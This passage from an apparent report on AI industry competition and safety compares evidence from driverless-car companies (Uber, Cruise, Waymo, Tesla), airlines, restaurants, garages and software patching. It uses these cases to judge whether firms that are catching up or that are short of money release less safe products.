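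Changes within a company over time would be better evidence than differences between companies. Meta's score rose while it trailed, and xAI's dropped sharply in the months before its models reached the frontier. Neither change supports the idea that safety practices improve as a company catches up and worsen as it falls behind. But these are only two companies over half a year, and changes in the index may explain part of both movements.

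## Evidence from driverless cars, airlines and other industries

Nine AI companies are too few to separate the effect of market position from other differences between them, and most of the evidence about them comes from documents. Driverless cars also run on AI, but their failures happen in the physical world, and police and regulators investigate them. Studies of older industries cover thousands of firms, though those firms' products are less like AI.

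### Uber and Cruise

Uber was already the largest American ride-hailing company when it set up a self-driving division in 2015, six years after Google started the project that became Waymo. Driverless taxis threatened Uber's whole business, and in 2016 its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called the technology "existential". Uber therefore had the same reason to hurry as a threatened incumbent, although it had no profits yet and so was not an incumbent in the sense used here.

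On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it recognised that a collision was imminent, but Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash. Uber relied in such cases on the operator in the driver's seat, whose phone was streaming a television show.

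The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and said Uber's "inadequate safety culture" had led to several contributing causes. The self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. It had cut the operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked whether they were watching the road. The board's chairman said Uber "did not make safety the top priority" (Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019)).

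Uber had also switched off the emergency braking installed by Volvo, the car's manufacturer. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the accident, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Both companies told investigators that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and that the brakes could not handle conflicting commands. After the crash, however, Uber made Volvo's braking available during automated driving and brought back the second operator. Uber could probably have taken both precautions earlier, and an ordinary risk assessment would have revealed the danger, so putting the cars on public roads was an unsafe release.

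Uber had a famous name and billions of dollars, so *R* and *A* should both have made it cautious. They may have failed to because Uber was in a hurry, or because it was inexperienced. Uber had hired dozens of robotics researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, but the NTSB found that its self-driving division lacked people with a background in safety management. A firm without such people can misjudge *p*, the probability of failure, however much it has to lose. If the managers of the incumbent in the worked example mistook a 10% risk for 3%, they would release the system even though the true expected result was a loss of 20.

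Cruise was a start-up that General Motors bought in 2016. In August 2023 California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. On October 2 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. Cruise says its car could not have avoided her. But the software mistook the impact for a collision with the side of the car, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath.

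Cruise showed, or tried to show, officials a video of the whole October 2023 collision, but connection problems kept some of them from seeing the car drag the pedestrian. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. A law firm that Cruise hired found that nobody had meant to deceive the regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators (Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024)). In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

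California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash. The company paused its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive and other senior managers resigned (OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024)). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. Cruise first offered California a $75,000 fine, when the state could have demanded $1.5 million (Fortune (2024)), and later settled for $112,500. That settlement, a federal civil penalty and the criminal fine totaled only about $2.1 million. Nearly all of the company's losses were in *R*, its future business, rather than *A*.

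A large *R* gives a firm a reason both to prevent failures and to hide them. If the worked example's incumbent thought it had a 40% chance of hiding a failure from its customers, it would count its *R* as 180 instead of 300, and the highest risk it accepts would rise from 5% to 20/280, or about 7%. A car crash is harder to hide than a failure in an AI company's internal tests, because a crash leaves witnesses and a damaged car.

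Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) says these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes responsible. Both companies had started later than Waymo and were trying to catch up. But two accidents are weak evidence that companies trying to catch up operate less safely, especially since a human driver started one of them.

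### Waymo's crash rate and its recalls

Waymo had a head start, a rich parent company, Alphabet, and no older taxi or car business to protect. It spent 11 years on development before it offered driverless rides to the public, in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer involving a serious injury or death (about 3 crashes instead of 58).

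The best independent check comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Companies had to report even trivial bumps to the government, but human drivers don't report about half of all crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes of automated cars between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They then compared Waymo's rate of such crashes with the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways.

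In about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that researchers judged a reasonable person would report, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small (IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). The overall rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo's own figure. Deciding which crashes to count required judgement, but two of the three researchers had to agree on each case.

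These averages do not mean that each of Waymo's decisions was safe. In December 2025 it recalled its cars because some had started moving again while a school bus was stopped with its red lights flashing (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). Waymo had already updated the software, but in November 2026 NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, began to investigate whether the update had worked. Most of the violations in question happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. In May the company recalled 3,791 cars over flooded roads, and NHTSA recorded that Waymo restricted where they could drive while it worked on a permanent remedy.

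The freeway recalls are the most relevant to release decisions. On April 11 and 19, 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into construction zones. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had made some changes, but on May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes where people were working. The committee restricted freeway driving again. Waymo began updating its software on June 16 and began returning to freeways on June 25 (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)). It resumed freeway trips for the public on July 29 (Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026)).

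The problem came back. Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. In one incident, a car tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets and recalled all 4,488 of its cars.

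Nobody was hurt in these incidents. But Waymo had known about the danger since April, and had twice returned to freeways with a remedy that did not work. It may have had good reason to think the second remedy would work, since it tried it for a month before readmitting the public. But by November 6 it had seen eight more incidents, and driverless cars were still entering closed lanes three days later. Waymo's own committee had stopped the cars in the spring, but in the autumn a regulator acted first. Waymo's safety figures cover only ordinary streets, so they cannot show whether its return to freeways was safe.

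### Tesla and the missing mileage

Tesla is an incumbent in car sales and an entrant in taxis. It began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. It had long sold driver-assistance software to car owners, who must watch the road and be ready to take over, so its technology was on far more roads than Waymo's. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in which a driver was using its Autopilot driver-assistance software.

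The evidence on Tesla's recent safety is weak. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, argues that crashes of Tesla's robotaxis and of cars using its driver-assistance software have risen faster than the miles they drive. For driver assistance, it counts 414 non-highway crashes in which airbags went off in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% from a year earlier. But more customers were using the software, and city driving, which is harder, rose from 36% to 42% of the miles. The shift to city driving could raise crashes per mile even if the software had not become worse.

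Companies must report crashes but not mileage. Among the companies the IIHS studied, only Waymo published how far its cars drove without a human, so nobody can rank Waymo, Cruise and Tesla by crash rate. About 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were serious enough for a police report, compared with 18% to 19% for the other companies. This could mean that Cruise had worse crashes or reported fewer minor ones. A firm with a good record has more reason to publish its mileage, so the best-documented firm is likely to be one of the safest. The same bias may affect comparisons of AI companies based on their disclosures.

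### New firms and inexperience

Airlines provide a larger test of whether newcomers are more dangerous. In 1978 the US Congress ended federal control of routes and fares, and dozens of new airlines began to compete with established ones. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins, in *Airline Safety: The Last Decade* (1989), found that flying had become safer overall, but that passengers' risk of death per flight was much higher on the new jet airlines than on the established ones.

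Fatal crashes are so rare that one accident can decide a comparison between new and established airlines. Suppose established airlines have one fatal crash in every 5 million flights, and new airlines make 2 million flights in total. If the new airlines are equally safe, they have a 67% chance of having no fatal crash. A single crash would make their crash rate 2.5 times that of the established airlines. In *New Entrants and Safety* (1989), Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler partly avoided this problem by also comparing maintenance spending and more frequent events, such as near-collisions in the air. They found no evidence that the new airlines were less safe. In 1996, however, the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that new airlines had higher rates of accidents, lesser incidents and enforcement actions between 1990 and 1994.

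ValuJet, a new low-cost airline, began flying in 1993 and expanded quickly. In May 1996 a fire brought down one of its planes in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had packed oxygen generators for transport without the caps that would have kept them from igniting. The NTSB blamed the contractor, ValuJet for failing to supervise it, and the regulator for its supervision of ValuJet. As at Uber, the company was not checking well enough to know how high the risk was, so nobody had to accept a high risk knowingly.

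A firm that knowingly takes risks needs to face larger losses, but an inexperienced one may need only training, inspections or access to other firms' accident reports, all of which airlines have had for decades. A firm's experience also depends on the people in it. Anthropic was new in 2021, but its founders had built large models at OpenAI. An old company with a new AI division may have nobody who has dealt with a serious failure.

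### Firms with little money

New airlines also tend to be small and short of cash. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) compared the accident records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their earlier operating profits, allowing for other differences between airlines. Less profitable airlines went on to have more accidents and incidents, and the relationship was strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample. An earlier study by Devra Golbe (1986) found no significant relationship between profits and accidents.

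Rose's result fits the theory that future profits make a firm careful, but it has other explanations. An airline that is losing money may cut back on maintenance even if its managers care about safety as much as before. Poor management can also cause both losses and accidents. For AI developers, cash may matter more than profits. OpenAI, for example, can pay for tests without making a profit, as long as investors keep funding it.

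Firms with too little money to pay for the harm they cause can also be drawn to dangerous work, because they escape most of the damages. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found that the number of small firms had grown more in industries where workers were more exposed to substances that can cause disease many years later. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

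Their study counts firms, not injuries, and small firms might have multiplied in those industries for reasons not shown in the data. Their explanation depends on the delay before workers fall ill, by which time a small company may have paid its profits to its owners and closed. Some harms from AI could also take years to appear, such as the effects of companion chatbots on children's development, but a catastrophe might happen suddenly.

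### Restaurants, airlines and the value of a name

In *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (2009), Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied brands using health inspection scores from Los Angeles County in the late 1990s. Diners can rarely see a kitchen, so a restaurant that skips cleaning is in a similar position to an AI developer that skips safety tests. Restaurants that belonged to chains were cleaner than independent ones, as the reputation models predict for a firm that sells many products under one name. Both kinds were cleaner in areas where restaurants depended more on repeat customers.

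Franchised restaurants, which use a chain's name but belong to local owners, were less clean than restaurants the chain owned. A local owner keeps all the savings from cleaning less, while the whole chain shares the damage to its name. A small business that builds a chatbot on a famous developer's model may be similarly tempted to do less to prevent mistakes if customers blame the developer for them.

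Reputation did not make restaurants in Los Angeles County as clean as they could be. Their hygiene scores improved when the county required them to display grades in their windows from 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003) estimated that the grades also reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader rejected this estimate in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). A major salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades appeared, and using the same method, they found an equally large improvement in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Restaurants may have improved what inspectors measured without making diners much safer, and AI companies could likewise raise their published safety scores without making their systems much safer.

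Airlines' share prices also fell after crashes that were their own fault, but not after other crashes, Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989). Investors evidently expected passengers and insurers to make the same distinction. But a firm can sometimes escape a bad reputation by changing its name, as ValuJet did in 1997 when it bought a smaller airline, AirTran, and took its name. A new company has less to lose by changing its name than one that has spent decades making its name familiar.

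### When customers want less safety

Fear of losing customers makes a company careful only if its customers want it to be. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel, studies a market where some customers want the opposite. Private garages in New York State test whether cars meet pollution limits, and the owner of a dirty car wants it to pass even though everyone else breathes the exhaust. The paper uses 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages to compare garages that have many competitors nearby with those that have few.

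Garages with more competitors passed considerably more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. New garages used leniency to attract customers. The state restricted the price of a test, so they could not simply charge less. Bennett and colleagues suggest that this restriction made competition over leniency worse.

This is the best evidence from another industry that entrants may offer less safety in order to grow. xAI's promise that Grok would answer "spicy" questions is similar, because some users want fewer refusals and the harm can fall on other people. Unlike a garage, however, an AI entrant can also compete by offering a cheaper or more capable model. Fewer refusals also wouldn't attract every customer, since businesses that buy AI systems often want them to refuse dangerous requests.

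In software security, competition had the opposite effect. Ashish Arora, Chris Forman, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang, in *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (2010), measured how long companies took to patch, or repair, flaws that appeared in several companies' products. Companies released patches faster when more of their direct rivals had the same flaw. They were also faster when the flaw affected companies in other markets, which did not compete for the same customers.

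Rivals matter here because customers, whose own computers hackers may break into, can see which companies have repaired the flaw. A patch from any company can also alert hackers to the flaw in other companies' products, which would explain why companies in other markets have an effect. A related 2010 study by Arora, Telang and two other colleagues found that a company was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once somebody had disclosed the flaw publicly.

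Competition made repairs faster, but this doesn't show that companies took more care before release. The same pressure could lead a company to launch an unfinished product early and patch it quickly, as software companies often do.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

The studies suggest different answers for different mechanisms, and the match with AI varies.

| Mechanism | Evidence from other industries | Match with AI |
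|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | Uber and some studies of new airlines suggest that newcomers are riskier | Good for new companies without safety staff, poor for those with experienced founders |
| Limited money | Less profitable airlines had more accidents, and small firms multiplied in hazardous industries | Good for small start-ups, poor for OpenAI and Anthropic except in a catastrophe |
| Reputation | Chain restaurants were cleaner than independent ones | Good for visible failures, poor for rare ones |
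| Customers want safety | Rivals made software companies patch faster | Good for false answers and for security flaws that affect customers |
| Customers want leniency | Rivals made garages pass more cars, and new garages were lenient to win business | Good for chatbots that sell themselves on having few restrictions |

Customers can judge some of AI's faults. A programmer notices and loses time when a model writes code that does not work, so competition should reduce such errors, much as it sped up patching. Competition should do much less to reduce fraud or catastrophes, because most of the victims are not customers.

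Driverless cars also have a reliable measure of exposure, miles driven, which general AI models lack. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo took until the summer of 2026 to drive about that far. Nobody counts the conversations in which a chatbot could have caused a serious injury but did not, and there is no record of ordinary human performance to compare it with. If even the leading driverless-car company needed years to produce evidence about deaths, a few months of use alone cannot show whether a new AI model carries a small risk of catastrophe.

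Carmakers and airlines also face more official investigation than AI companies do. After the deaths in Tempe and on the ValuJet flight, the NTSB examined the companies' records and published what they had done wrong, so competitors could learn from it. California could take Waymo's cars off its freeways within a week of the November incidents because it licenses them. No US agency licenses chatbots in this way, and AI companies mostly investigate their own failures. Cruise's conduct shows how much regulators can miss when they rely on a company's own account, even of an accident on a public street.
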